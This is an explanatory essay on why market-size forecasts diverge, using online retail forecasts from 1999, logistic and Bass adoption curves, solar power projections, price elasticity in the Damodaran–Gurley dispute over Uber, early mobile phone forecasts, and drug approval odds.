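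Differences in scope account for much of this spread. BCG included $6.8 billion from manufacturers, auctions between individuals and other sellers that most researchers left out. Without that, its estimate is $26.3 billion. Without travel as well, which the research firm eMarketer put at $5.95 billion, it falls to about $20 billion, which still includes the income of online stockbrokers. Forrester also counted travel, and its estimate without it is about $14 billion, close to the official figure.

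The choice of base mattered because five years of forecast growth multiplied it by about nine. Forrester's *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* implies growth of 56% a year over that period. The same growth from BCG's base would have given about $300 billion.

Forrester forecast that the number of households shopping online would rise from 17 million to 49 million and then level off at around 50 million, while yearly spending per household would rise from $1,167 to $3,738. On a logarithmic scale, the extra households account for 47% of the growth and the higher spending per household for 53%. Forrester expected spending to rise as shoppers started buying everyday items such as groceries online. A year earlier, InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003* had reported that Forrester expected groceries to be slow to catch on.

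According to ClickZ's *Consumer E-Commerce Growth Expectations May Be Unrealistic*, Steckel thought such forecasts were too high and expected online purchasing to grow by 50% in 2000, 30% a year for the next year or two, and then 20% a year for a year or two. Five years of growth at 50%, 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% would multiply a market by 3.65, taking Forrester's $20.2 billion to $74 billion.

The $74 billion is calculated from Steckel's forecast of the number of buyers and assumes that spending per buyer stays the same. Steckel did not forecast dollars. Steckel expected the number of buyers to grow 2.5-fold to threefold in five years, and Forrester's forecast of 2.8-fold growth in households falls within that range. The dollar figures differ because Forrester also expected each buyer to spend three times as much.

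### What happened by 2004

The Census Bureau first estimated 2004 online retail sales at $69.2 billion, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *U.S. e-Commerce Keeps Rising* (2005). The bureau's *E-commerce 2004* raised the estimate to $71 billion, and the current series, *E-Commerce Retail Sales* in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, adds up to $70.3 billion. At first sight, Steckel's growth rates were almost exactly right and Forrester's forecast was 2.6 times too high.

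Forrester's forecast of $184 billion for 2004 included travel and the official count does not, so comparing the two is unfair to Forrester. Forrester later ran the Shop.org survey itself and counted 2004 sales of $141.4 billion with travel and $89.0 billion without. Its forecast was 30% higher than the total with travel.

The $74 billion figure is close to $70 billion by a coincidence of the same kind, because it was calculated from a base that included travel. Applied to the Census Bureau's $15 billion, Steckel's growth rates give $55 billion, which is 22% too low.

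| | 1999 | 2004 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester's forecast | $20.2 billion | $184 billion | 56% |
| Steckel's growth rates on Forrester's base | $20.2 billion | $74 billion | 30% |
| Census Bureau's count | $15 billion | $70 billion | 36% |
| Shop.org's count, with travel | $33.1 billion | $141 billion | 34% |

Both counts in the last rows show growth in the mid-30s percent, although one is twice the size of the other. Shop.org's figures probably understate growth slightly, because the 1999 figure included stockbroking and the categories Forrester listed for 2004 did not. Steckel's rates were therefore closer to actual growth than Forrester's, but too low.

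In the official series, yearly sales first passed $184 billion in 2011, seven years later than Forrester forecast. With travel included, they probably passed it in 2006, since Forrester itself expected $172.4 billion for 2005.

By 2001 forecasters had another year of data and had watched many online shops go bankrupt. eMarketer's *eCommerce* (2001) collected forecasts from about twenty firms. The table gives six of them and the growth each implies.

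| Forecaster | 2000 | 2004 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter (without travel) | $24.0 billion | $83.0 billion | 36% |
| eMarketer | $38.3 billion | $125.6 billion | 35% |
| Gartner (all North America) | $29.3 billion | $142.0 billion | 48% |
| Forrester | $48.2 billion | $207.0 billion | 44% |
| IDC | $53.4 billion | $228.8 billion | 44% |
| Keenan Vision | $54.0 billion | $571.0 billion | 80% |

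The highest forecast for 2004 is nearly seven times the lowest. Most of these firms expected similar growth, but their base figures for a year that had already ended differed more than twofold. IDC's forecast is 2.8 times Jupiter's, and on a logarithmic scale 79% of that gap comes from their base figures. Keenan Vision, which counted categories that others left out, is the exception. Its base was close to IDC's, and the gap between those two forecasts comes almost entirely from different growth rates.

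Gartner's forecast of $142 billion nearly matched Shop.org's count, but with forecasts ranging from $83 billion to $571 billion, one was likely to be close by chance. Forrester had raised its 2004 forecast from $184 billion to $207 billion despite the bankruptcies, but eMarketer cut its 2004 forecast by 28% between March and September 2001. It cited the weaker economy and a switch to the government's figures.

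### The logistic curve

None of these firms simply extended past growth, which would have produced implausible forecasts. *Chasing Retail's Tail* (Davis, 2000) cited Forrester's estimates that web retail rose from $700 million in 1996 to $20 billion in 1999, tripling every year. Five more years at that pace would have taken it past $5 trillion, twice the $2.6 trillion that Americans then spent in all shops. Anyone who extends a young market's growth, including the recent growth of AI companies' revenue, has to decide when it will slow.

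The simplest curve that starts fast and then slows is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

- A(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by time t, measured in years.
- K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption flattens.
- r is the growth rate at the start, before the ceiling has any effect. Growth is continuous here, so r = 0.5 means about 65% a year.
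- t₀ is the midpoint, the time at which adoption reaches half the ceiling.
- e is the constant 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.

A logistic adoption curve is S-shaped. Its percentage growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − A/K), where r is the growth rate when adoption is near zero, A is current adoption and K is the ceiling. The growth rate has therefore fallen by a tenth when adoption reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and by half when adoption reaches half.

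Forecasters have difficulty estimating the ceiling on adoption early because its only sign in the data is a slowdown in growth, which is tiny while adoption is low.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Long before the midpoint, the term e^(−r(t − t₀)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the formula hardly matters. Dropping it leaves

A(t) ≈ K × e^(−r·t₀) × e^(r·t)

Well before its midpoint, a logistic adoption curve grows almost exponentially. A forecaster can estimate the growth rate r from how steeply the data rise and the product K × e^(−r·t₀) from how high they are, but cannot separate the ceiling K from the midpoint t₀, because a high ceiling with a late midpoint can give the same product as a low ceiling with an early one.

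For example, if the ceiling is 10 times higher, the product of the ceiling and e^(−r·t₀) stays the same if e^(−r·t₀) is 10 times smaller. This happens when the midpoint t₀ is ln(10) ÷ r years later, or about 4.6 years at r = 0.5.

The table compares two such curves, both with r = 0.5. The first has a ceiling of 10% and reaches its midpoint in year 10. The second has a ceiling of 100% and reaches its midpoint in year 14.6.

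| Year | Adoption, ceiling 10% | Adoption, ceiling 100% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067% | 0.067% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.180% | 0.183% | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.474% | 0.495% | 1.04 |
| 6 | 1.19% | 1.34% | 1.12 |
| 8 | 2.69% | 3.55% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 1.8 |
| 15 | 9.2% | 54.9% | 5.9 |
| 20 | 9.9% | 93.7% | 9.4 |

In year 4 the curves differ by only 4%, and real data are rarely accurate enough to distinguish them. The Census Bureau later revised its first estimate of 2004 online sales by almost 3%, and private estimates for 2000 differed by a factor of more than two. A 4% error in year 4 therefore leads to a ninefold difference in year 20, even if the calculations are correct.

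More years of data help. By year 10 the low-ceiling curve has reached half its ceiling and its growth rate has fallen to half the original, which is easy to see. But by then, the people who needed a forecast have already made their decision about whether to build a factory.

Forecasters usually fill the gap with outside knowledge about the ceiling. Forrester judged that about 50 million households would ever shop online. Steckel linked models of personal computer ownership, internet access and online shopping, with each limiting the next, and observed that the first two were approaching a plateau. Even the number of people already online was in dispute. The Census Bureau counted 59 million American internet users in September 1999, and Nielsen/Netratings counted 118.4 million people with access that December.

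Such a ceiling holds only while the limiting product stays the same. Steckel named handheld devices as one way to raise the limit but thought they would mostly move existing users to a new screen. American online retail sales reached $1.25 trillion in 2025, 18 times their 2004 level. Nobody could have predicted that total from the plateau in computer ownership, though it doesn't contradict Steckel's forecast, which covered five years and counted buyers rather than sales.

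### The effect of a delay

Published forecasts nearly always name a year, such as 2030 or 2035, so they are very sensitive to when growth begins. A market that grows by 60% a year multiplies by 1.6⁵, or about 10.5, in five years. Two forecasters who disagree only about when sales will start, by five years, will therefore differ about tenfold in any year when both forecasts still show 60% growth.

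The effect of a delay depends on the growth rate. At 25% a year, a five-year delay changes the figure threefold, and at 10% a year only 1.6-fold. The effect also shrinks as the market nears saturation. In the table above, moving the 100% curve five years later cuts adoption in year 10 from 9.1% to 0.8%, an elevenfold change. By year 25, the same delay changes adoption by only 6%.

A tenfold gap between two forecasts for 2035 may come from a modest disagreement about timing. Comparing the dates when each forecaster expects the market to reach a certain size is one way to check. Forrester's forecast of $184 billion for 2004 was 30% too high by Forrester's own later count, or about two years early. Stating the error in years is more useful to a retailer planning warehouses, who could still have used the forecast by building a little later. A two-year delay could bankrupt a company with only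 two years of cash left.

### The Bass model

The logistic curve gives a shape but no reason for it. The marketing scholar Frank Bass supplied one in 1969 by splitting buyers into two groups. Some people buy because of advertising or news reports, whatever others do. The rest copy people who already own the product. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, call the result the best-known basic model in new-product forecasting. In yearly steps it is

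Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁ = p × (m − Yₜ₋₁) + q × (Yₜ₋₁ ÷ m) × (m − Yₜ₋₁)

- Yₜ is the total number of people who have adopted by the end of year t, so the left-hand side is the number of new adopters that year.
- m is the total number who will ever adopt, the ceiling expressed as a number of people.
- p is the coefficient of innovation, the chance that someone who has not yet bought will do so independently this year.
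- q is the coefficient of imitation, which sets how strongly existing owners influence the others.

The term (m − Yₜ₋₁) is the number of people who have not yet adopted. In the first year nobody owns the product, so there is no one to copy and p × m people adopt. As ownership spreads, the fraction Yₜ₋₁ ÷ m grows and imitation accounts for a larger share of new adoption. First-time purchases peak and then fall because few people are left. If p were zero and time ran continuously, the model would be a logistic curve with r = q, and it would need at least one owner to start.

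*Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* plots the model for two values of each coefficient. With the same values, the yearly formula gives the following shares of the eventual market.

| p | q | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.40 | 28% | 81% |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 20% | 51% |
| 0.005 | 0.40 | 5% | 28% |
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 4% | 12% |

All four rows have the same ceiling, yet after ten years the highest is nearly seven times the lowest. The coefficient p matters most in the early years, because a product with few independent buyers spends years with hardly any owners for others to copy. This has much the same effect as a late start.

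Copying, the mechanism in the model, is only one explanation of the S shape. Goodwin and colleagues describe extensions in which people buy because a network becomes more useful as it grows, as telephones did, or to keep up with people they admire. Other extensions add price or advertising. A good fit to past data doesn't show which of these is at work, and a forecaster needs to know that to predict whether a price cut will speed adoption.

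The Bass model also predicts first purchases rather than revenue. The difference is small in the early years for washing machines, which few people replace quickly, but very large for online shopping, where the same household buys again every month. A market-size forecast built on the model therefore needs a separate estimate of yearly spending per adopter, the factor on which Forrester and Steckel disagreed.

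### How fitted curves go wrong

A forecaster with a few years of sales can let a computer choose the values of m, p and q that come closest to the data. In Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, the authors examined three patterns that kept turning up in studies that did this:

- The estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data.
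- The estimated imitation coefficient tends to fall as researchers add later years.
- It also tends to fall as the estimated ceiling rises.

Suppose 5 million households own a product when an analyst fits an adoption curve. The fitted ceiling will often be not far above 5 million, so the analyst will forecast that growth is nearly over. Two years later, 9 million households own the product, and a new fit puts the ceiling not far above 9 million. The analyst underestimates the ceiling each time, even though the method and the data are both respectable.

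The other two patterns come from the ambiguity in the logistic table, where a fast climb to a low ceiling and a slower climb to a high one look alike at the start. As later data rule out the low ceiling, the estimated ceiling rises and the estimated imitation coefficient falls.

Wagenvoort (2026), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, tested standard fitting methods on simulated data, where the true ceiling is known, and found that they underestimate it on average. The bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve. A plausible reason is that a chance dip in the latest figures looks like the start of a plateau, while a chance rise just looks like continued exponential growth.

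Wagenvoort's correction relies on the growth rate and the size of the random noise, which the same fits estimate fairly well. It simulates many histories with that growth and noise, fits a curve to each, and measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short of the ceiling used in the simulations. It then raises the original ceiling estimate to compensate. For electric vehicles and solar panels, the corrected estimates point to continued growth.

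Correcting for the bias removes the average error, but Wagenvoort found that individual estimates of the ceiling also vary widely, so a corrected estimate for a single product can still be several times too high or too low. The bias is a reason to distrust a fitted curve that flattens just beyond its last data point, but it doesn't justify any particular higher estimate.

### Forecasting by analogy

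A new product has no sales data before launch, so forecasters often borrow a curve from an older product. For example, they fit the Bass model to the sales history of DVD players and assume the new device will follow the same path. Goodwin and colleagues reviewed the research on this method and two alternatives, managers' judgement and surveys of potential customers. They concluded that no single method is adequate, but that formal models should be at the core of the process, with judgement feeding into them.

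The weak point is the choice of the older product. Goodwin and colleagues cite evidence that people choosing between options tend to use less information than people estimating a quantity, so the choice may be superficial. It also has large consequences, because past transitions have differed greatly in speed. In Wagenvoort's review of past studies, cars went from 10% to 90% of the market they shared with horses in 12 years, whereas synthetic fibres took 58 years to make the same gain against natural ones.

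On a logistic curve, the time a product takes to go from 10% to 90% of its market equals ln(81) ÷ r, or 4.39 ÷ r, where r is the annual growth rate. Cars had a growth rate of 0.37, which implies about 12 years, and synthetic fibres had a rate of 0.076, which implies about 58 years. A new product that starts with 1% of its market would have 28% after ten years if it grew as fast as cars did, and 2% if it grew as fast as synthetic fibres. The choice of analogy therefore produces a 13-fold gap between forecasts, even if they assume the same price and market size.

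Forecasters can reduce the problem by using many past products instead of one and reporting the spread, but few do. Goodwin and colleagues found that research on new products concentrates almost entirely on single-number forecasts and rarely includes even a simple range.

Averaging over different groups of customers can also mislead forecasters. Goodwin and colleagues describe a new drug with two groups of patients. Those with severe symptoms were already waiting for it at launch, and those with mild symptoms came later, perhaps because the launch had made them aware of it. A forecaster who fitted one curve to the early sales would have mistaken a backlog for the start of sustained growth.

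### 120 growth paths

Wagenvoort's thesis contains the broadest test of whether past technologies can guide forecasts for new ones. Wagenvoort, François Lafond, Doyne Farmer and others collected 120 historical growth paths spanning several centuries. They compared curves by fitting each to the early part of a path and checking the fit against the rest.

The more flexible Bertalanffy–Richards curve, with its asymmetry fixed at one setting, predicted the later data better than the logistic curve and explained nearly 95% of the variation across technologies. The logistic curve is symmetrical, so adoption levels off near the ceiling in the same way that it rises from zero, but most real paths are lopsided. On a logistic curve, yearly growth in users peaks at half the ceiling, so a forecaster can estimate the ceiling by doubling the number of users at the peak. This gives the wrong ceiling when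 the curve is lopsided, because growth then peaks at some other point.

The researchers then used the common pattern to forecast technologies that are still growing. The method produces a range of outcomes with probabilities instead of a single line. If the ranges are well calibrated, a 90% range should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The researchers tested this on past technologies and found that the ranges were about right.

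The test's results describe only technologies that succeeded, because the data cleaning required a complete S-curve, and a technology that stalled early or disappeared doesn't have one. For a product that may fail, the forecaster has to multiply the forecast by the chance that the product follows such a curve.

Outside events can also change an adoption curve that looked settled. Wagenvoort cites a well-known energy model in which each fuel replaces the previous one along a logistic curve. The model implied that oil's share of British energy would be close to zero by 2000, but oil still supplies almost 30%. Wagenvoort notes that the thesis's method has the same weakness.

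### Solar power

Forecasts of online shopping have been both too high and too low, but forecasts of solar power have repeatedly been too low. The best-known official forecasts come from large computer models of the energy system and the economy. Scenarios from these models feed into the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Studies that Wagenvoort reviews found that solar forecasts were often 10 to 20 times too low. Solar power's share of the world's electricity rose from 3% in 2020 to 7% in 2024.

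A moderate error in the assumed growth rate can produce a tenfold error in a market-size forecast. If a market grows by 40% a year for ten years and the forecaster assumed 11%, the forecast will be about ten times too low. The market will have reached the forecast size about seven years early.

Several studies trace the error to limits that modellers built into their models. Some modellers capped the growth of any energy source more tightly than the historical record supports. Others set a floor under the cost of solar panels. One comparison found that nearly all the major models assumed a solar plant would still cost about €1 per watt or more in 2050, although the average in 2019 was already €0.995. Cost had fallen by 20% to 24% with each doubling of total production. The error recurs after every update because new data correct a model's starting point but leave its cap or floor in place.

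Modellers build scenarios to show what would follow from given policies and assumptions, and they don't attach probabilities to them. A scenario with little solar power can therefore be correct for a world with weak climate policy. This reasoning justifies single scenarios better than it justifies the whole collection. Wagenvoort found that low solar growth is over-represented in the scenarios behind the IPCC's sixth assessment, compared with what past technologies would suggest. Governments and investors who read those scenarios as a range of likely futures would have planned for too little solar power.

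Wagenvoort's forecast for solar power in 2050 has a midpoint of about 80 petawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. This is higher than nearly all the IPCC scenarios and the International Energy Agency's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050. The midpoint for wind is about 5 petawatt-hours, below many of the IPCC scenarios' targets, so the method doesn't give high forecasts for all renewable energy.

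The solar estimate of 80 petawatt-hours should carry less weight than the range around it. The 90% range for solar runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours, a 36-fold difference, while the range for wind runs from 4 to 17. The upper end for solar would be nearly six times today's useful energy consumption. Reaching it would require uses for electricity that do not yet exist on that scale, and a curve fitted to past growth cannot show whether they will appear.

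## Whether a cheaper product enlarges the market

Solar power may find new uses if it keeps getting cheaper, but each unit sold will bring in less money. A lower price enlarges a market's revenue only if the quantity sold rises by more than enough to make up for it. Forecasters who agree about the product, the date and even the future price can still disagree widely about how much more people will buy.

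### Price elasticity

Suppose a shop sells 1,000 lamps a year at $10 each, which brings in $10,000, and then halves the price. It now has to sell twice as many lamps to bring in the same revenue. Selling 1.5 times as many would reduce revenue to $7,500, while selling four times as many would double it to $20,000.

*Price elasticity* is the percentage change in the quantity sold that results from a 1% change in price. For a change as large as a halving, the logarithmic version is safer:

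ε = ln(Q₂ ÷ Q₁) ÷ ln(P₂ ÷ P₁)

Here P₁ and Q₁ are the price and quantity before the change, and P₂ and Q₂ are the price and quantity after it. The elasticity is −0.58 in the first lamp case and −2 in the second. Simple percentage changes would give −1 in the first case, because quantity rose 50% and price fell 50%. An elasticity of −1 should leave revenue unchanged, but the shop lost a quarter of its revenue.

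If the price elasticity of demand, ε, stays constant, a price change from P₁ to P₂ multiplies revenue by (P₂ ÷ P₁)^(1 + ε). A price cut therefore enlarges the market if the elasticity is below −1, and shrinks it if the elasticity is between −1 and 0. Suppose two forecasters agree that a price will fall to a tenth of today's. If one assumes an elasticity of −0.58, the market shrinks to 0.38 times its present size. If the other assumes −2, it grows tenfold. Their forecasts differ 26-fold only because they assume different elasticities. The elasticity matters just as much for robotaxi fares and for AI, where prices are falling fast.

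In the four-factor formula, price affects both the share adopting and the yearly spending per adopter. A forecaster who lowers the price and changes nothing else assumes that demand does not respond to price, which is an elasticity of zero. Mauboussin and Callahan tell investors to check elasticity when they estimate a total addressable market, and they open their guide with a dispute over how far a market would expand.

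### The dispute over Uber

Uber's app matches passengers with drivers, and the company keeps part of each fare. In June 2014 investors bought shares at a price that valued it at $17 billion. In *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches* (2014), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued it at $5.9 billion. He took its market to be the world's taxis and limousines. Published estimates gave $20 billion to $25 billion for Tokyo alone, $14 billion for Britain and $11 billion for the United States. Damodaran added $50 billion for everywhere else, so about half of his $100 billion base figure rested on his own judgement.

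Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist who had invested in Uber and sat on its board, argued in *How to Miss by a Mile* (2014), on the blog Above the Crowd, that Damodaran's assumptions could plausibly be 25 times too low. As Uber grew in a city, drivers spent less time waiting between rides, so Uber could attract more riders by cutting fares without cutting drivers' earnings. People could also use Uber in suburbs where nobody could hail a taxi, and they used it instead of renting a car or driving home after dinner.

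Gurley then added car owners. There were about a billion cars in the world, and he put the cost of running one at $6,000 a year, a third less than the American Automobile Association's $9,000 for the United States. That makes $6 trillion a year, of which services like Uber might take 2.5% to 12.5%.

| | Damodaran | Gurley |
|---|---|---|
| Taxis and limousines in 2014 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
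| Expanded market for hired rides | $183 billion in 2024 | $300 billion to $600 billion, no date |
| Spending taken from car ownership | Not counted | $150 billion to $750 billion |
| Total market | $183 billion | $450 billion to $1.3 trillion |
| Uber's share | 10% | 56% of the smallest market, about 20% of the one Gurley thought likelier |
| Fares paid to Uber | $18 billion | $250 billion |

Damodaran expected Uber to keep 20% of fares, so he projected revenue of about $3.6 billion in ten years. By his calculation, the $17 billion price made sense only if the market were about three times as large as he expected or Uber's share of it more than twice as large.

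Gurley's factor of 25 overstated the gap between the two estimates because it compared $250 billion with 10% of the 2014 market. Against the $18 billion that Damodaran expected for 2024, the factor was about 14. Damodaran had also allowed for Uber to enlarge the market, although Gurley wrote that sizing it by existing taxis implied that Uber would have no effect on its size. Damodaran assumed growth of 6% a year, compared with 2% to 3% in mature taxi markets, and later explained in *How Do You Value A Company Like Uber?* that this allowed for Uber to enlarge the market by about 40%. Gurley expected Uber to at least triple it.

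Gurley's best evidence came from San Francisco, where Uber started. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said in June 2014 that the city had spent about $120 million a year on taxis and limousines when Uber was founded, and that Uber's business there was already several times that. The evidence that Uber would replace cars was much thinner, consisting of stories about people who had sold theirs and articles about young Americans losing interest in driving. Each percentage point of the $6 trillion adds $60 billion to the market, so a small change in the assumed share made a large difference. The $6 trillion was also doubtful. A quarter of the cars were American, and if those cost $9,000 a year each, the rest must have averaged $5,000, which seems high for a group that includes many poorer countries.

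Damodaran (2014) replied within days in *Possible, Plausible and Probable*. He conceded that Gurley knew far more about Uber, and he sorted the new markets by how likely they were. He classed replacing car ownership as merely possible and valued it as an option worth $2 billion to $3 billion. Young people might own fewer cars because they had student debt and poor job prospects. He also doubted that Uber would dominate worldwide. A large fleet in New York shortens waits there but not in Miami, so different companies could win different cities.

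### What Uber became

The ride business grew faster than Damodaran had expected. Uber took six years to reach a billion rides, in December 2015, and six more months to reach two billion (Damodaran 2016, *The Ride Sharing Business*).

Damodaran's 2014 forecast ran to 2024, when Uber reported about $83 billion of ride bookings, the total passengers paid including taxes and tolls. That is 4.5 times the $18 billion in his forecast and a third of Gurley's $250 billion. Uber's revenue from rides was about $25 billion, seven times the revenue Damodaran forecast. Bookings are the fairer comparison because in some countries Uber now records payments to drivers as a cost instead of deducting them from revenue.

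Gurley was right that the taxi market was a poor guide. Uber's $83 billion in bookings equalled 45% of the whole market Damodaran expected for 2024, even though taxis and rival apps still carried many passengers. But that total is also well within Gurley's expanded market for hired rides, so it doesn't support the idea that Uber would replace a tenth of car ownership. Damodaran was right that the advantages of size were mostly local. In 2016 Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi Chuxing, the market leader there.

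Neither estimate included food delivery, which brought Uber about $75 billion of bookings in 2024, nearly as much as rides. Delivery helps explain why the company was worth more than $150 billion that year, a figure Siegler (2024) cited in a post mocking the $6 billion estimate. Uber's market value is therefore a poor test of which estimate of the ride market was better.

### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

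Gurley's post compared Damodaran's estimate to a forecast that McKinsey reportedly gave AT&T in 1980, that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was 109 million, about 120 times as many.

AT&T very probably did use a figure of 900,000 for the United States, but McKinsey's part in it is uncertain. Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing in the mid-1990s, attributed the figure to AT&T's own Bell Labs. According to *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, a company history, AT&T filed the projection with the Federal Communications Commission, where the cable operator McCaw found it in 1981 and decided to apply for mobile licences. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* has the same passage word for word, so the two count as one source. The passage does not mention McKinsey. Gurley quoted the McKinsey version from an article found through a tweet, and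 *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), from the newsletter So What?, describes it as a forecast for the whole world.

It is also uncertain whether low forecasts led AT&T to give up its mobile licences when the government broke up the company in 1984. Ten years later, AT&T paid $11.5 billion for McCaw. *Breaking Ma Bell* (Gregson, 2001) calls the reasons for giving up the licences "urban legend" and reports three: AT&T believed the low forecasts, it gave the licences up as a strategic move, or it expected the government not to let it keep them.

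A similar forecast is better documented. Time's *Shocker* reproduces Motorola's forecast, printed in a trade magazine in November 1980, of 207,399 phones in ten large American markets by 2000. Even if those markets had only a fifth of the country's eventual subscribers, the forecast was about 100 times too low.

Only the newsletter gives reasons for the 900,000 figure, listing bulky handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high cost. It is a weak source, but all four were true of the early product. The first commercial handset weighed two and a half pounds and cost $3,995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An evolution from talk to text*. By the mid-1990s, Sheth and Sisodia reported, the cheapest handsets cost less than $100 and many carriers gave them away to win subscribers. The weight of a typical phone fell by more than half between 1992 and 1994. Coverage began in one city in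 1983 and reached all 734 American licence areas by 1992.

Better phones explain only part of the error. In the Fortune article *Mobile phones*, Leinster (1984) expected nearly a million subscribers by 1990 even if prices stayed at their introductory level of about $2,500 to equip a car. The industry passed a million less than four years after its launch in October 1983, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless. Subscriber numbers had therefore passed the forecast for 2000 by 1987, and that forecast was probably too low even for the expensive car phone of the day.

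Falling prices enlarged the market. By Sheth and Sisodia's figures, the average subscriber paid $197 a month in 1985 and about $70 in the mid-1990s. A million subscribers at $197 a month would have paid $2.4 billion a year, while 20 million at $70 paid $16.8 billion, about seven times as much.

The service improved and the customers changed, so this ratio is not an elasticity. Business users bought 71% of phones in 1988 but made up less than half of customers by 1994, and the new customers called less. Call prices fell less than spending per subscriber did, since each area had only two carriers and they often charged nearly the same.

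Elasticity can also change as a price falls. Leinster quoted the chairman of Tandy, owner of the Radio Shack stores, who believed that goods other than cars reached a mass market only below $1,000. If he was right, a forecaster could have learned little from a price cut from $4,000 to $2,000 about what a cut to $500 would do.

### Why both shortcuts fail

A forecast based on sales of an older product counts only the people who bought that product at its old price. It leaves out people who would buy something cheaper or better, and they can outnumber the existing customers. Stratechery's *Why Uber is Worth $18.2 Billion* compared this method to treating typewriter sales as the upper limit on personal computer sales.

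The error is worse if the old market was short of supply. At the end of 1983, New York's earlier radiophone service had 12 channels, about 630 subscribers and a waiting list of at least 2,000. The number of channels limited its revenue, which therefore understated the demand for phones. Taxis were also in short supply. New York had 11,787 licensed taxis in 1937 and 13,605 in 2014, and Gurley noted that a licence could sell for more than $1 million in some cities, a sign that passengers would have paid for many more rides.

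Assuming without evidence that a market will expand produces the opposite error. In the 1990s several companies planned satellite phones that would work anywhere on earth. *Forecasting Market Demand for New Telecommunications Services* (McBurney, Parsons and Green, 2000) describes how the companies raised much of the money because surveys of potential customers had indicated enough demand. One estimate put the market at 30 million customers or more by 2005. Two of the three operators, Iridium and ICO, went bankrupt.

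Forecasts for ordinary mobile phones had been too low year after year, so optimism about satellite phones must have seemed reasonable. But satellite networks took eight years or more to plan and build, and customers' alternatives improved in the meantime. Survey answers are also weak evidence about products that people have never used. McBurney and colleagues describe a common practice of counting as buyers 80% of those who answer "very likely", 65% of those who answer "likely" and even half of the undecided.

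Surveys can still be useful if they state the product's terms. AT&T (1991) reported that more than half of American households would be interested in a small wireless phone if service were already widely available. Readers could at least see that the figure depended on coverage and handset size, and watch whether those conditions were met.

### Evidence of real expansion

A price trial is the most direct test. The seller cuts the price in some cities, leaves it alone in similar ones, and compares sales. The comparison is needed because a young market grows even without a price cut. Suppose fares fall 20% in one city and rides rise 50%, while rides rise 20% in similar cities with no cut. The cut itself then raised rides by a factor of only 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25. That is an elasticity of −1, so cheaper fares add nothing to revenue. Without the comparison cities, the elasticity would appear to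 be −1.8, and a forecaster would predict a larger market.

Trials also separate the effect of price from that of convenience. Suppose Uber's fares were 30% below taxi fares and spending on hired cars tripled. Rides would have risen 4.3-fold, and if price were the only cause, the elasticity would be about −4. But much of that increase would probably have come from shorter waits and easier payment, which further price cuts would not repeat. Gurley wrote that Uber's price elasticity was high but gave no figure.

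The other good test is how use per customer changes over time. Gurley suggested asking moderate and heavy Uber users how their spending compared with what they used to spend on taxis and limousines, and reported that most of his acquaintances spent more than three times as much. The question is a good one, but asking only these users overstates the increase, because heavy users are the ones whose spending rose. A forecaster should follow everyone who joined in a given month, including those who quit. The average over all current customers can understate growth, as it did for mobile phones, where the average fell while the market grew.

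An estimate of market growth has to include what customers spent on the older product, or spending that only moved to the new one will be counted as growth. Ward and Woroch (2004), in *Usage Substitution between Mobile Telephone and Fixed line in the U.S*, used a large household survey from 1999 to 2001 and estimated that Americans would have used their fixed lines about 50% more if mobile prices had not fallen. Mobile companies gained those calls, but the telephone market as a whole grew by less than the mobile companies did.

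A price trial is informative only if the seller can afford to keep the price. When Uber was spending investors' money to grow, Naked Capitalism's *Can Uber Ever Deliver?* (2017) argued that nothing showed a profitable Uber could keep offering better service at lower cost. Uber later became profitable and its bookings kept growing, so demand did not depend entirely on investors' subsidies. But a forecaster who had measured demand at the subsidised fares of 2014 would still have needed to know what fares a profitable Uber would charge.

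## Products that may never reach the market: biotechnology

Uber's service was already running when Damodaran and Gurley argued about its market, but a drug company has to forecast sales years before it knows whether the drug works. Most drugs that enter human trials never go on sale. The four-factor formula assumes there will be a product to buy, so a drug forecast needs a fifth factor, the probability that the drug reaches the market.

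### Conditional forecasts and expected sales

A *conditional forecast* holds only if a stated event happens. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of approval and would sell $2 billion a year if approved. The conditional forecast is $2 billion. The *expected value* multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results:

expected sales = 10% × $2 billion + 90% × $0 = $200 million

Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of never reaching the market and would sell $2 billion if approved. Its expected sales are $200 million, although its actual sales would be either zero or $2 billion. The $200 million average suits an investor who owns shares in dozens of companies developing such drugs. A manager deciding how large a factory the drug would need after approval should use the $2 billion, and a start-up with no other product should mostly consider the 90% chance of selling nothing.

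Ten percent is close to the real rate. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, and two data firms measured how often drugs moved from one stage of testing to the next between 2011 and 2020. About 52% got through phase I, the first small safety trials in people. Of the drugs in phase II, which looks for signs that a drug works, 28.9% got through, as did 57.8% of those in phase III, the large trials meant to settle whether it works. US regulators then approved 90.6% of applications. Multiplying the four rates gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering phase I will be approved.

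The table applies those rates to a drug that would sell $2 billion if approved.

| Stage the drug has reached | Chance of approval | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|
| Starting phase I | 7.9% | $157 million |
| Starting phase II | 15.1% | $303 million |
| Starting phase III | 52.4% | $1.05 billion |
| Application filed | 90.6% | $1.81 billion |

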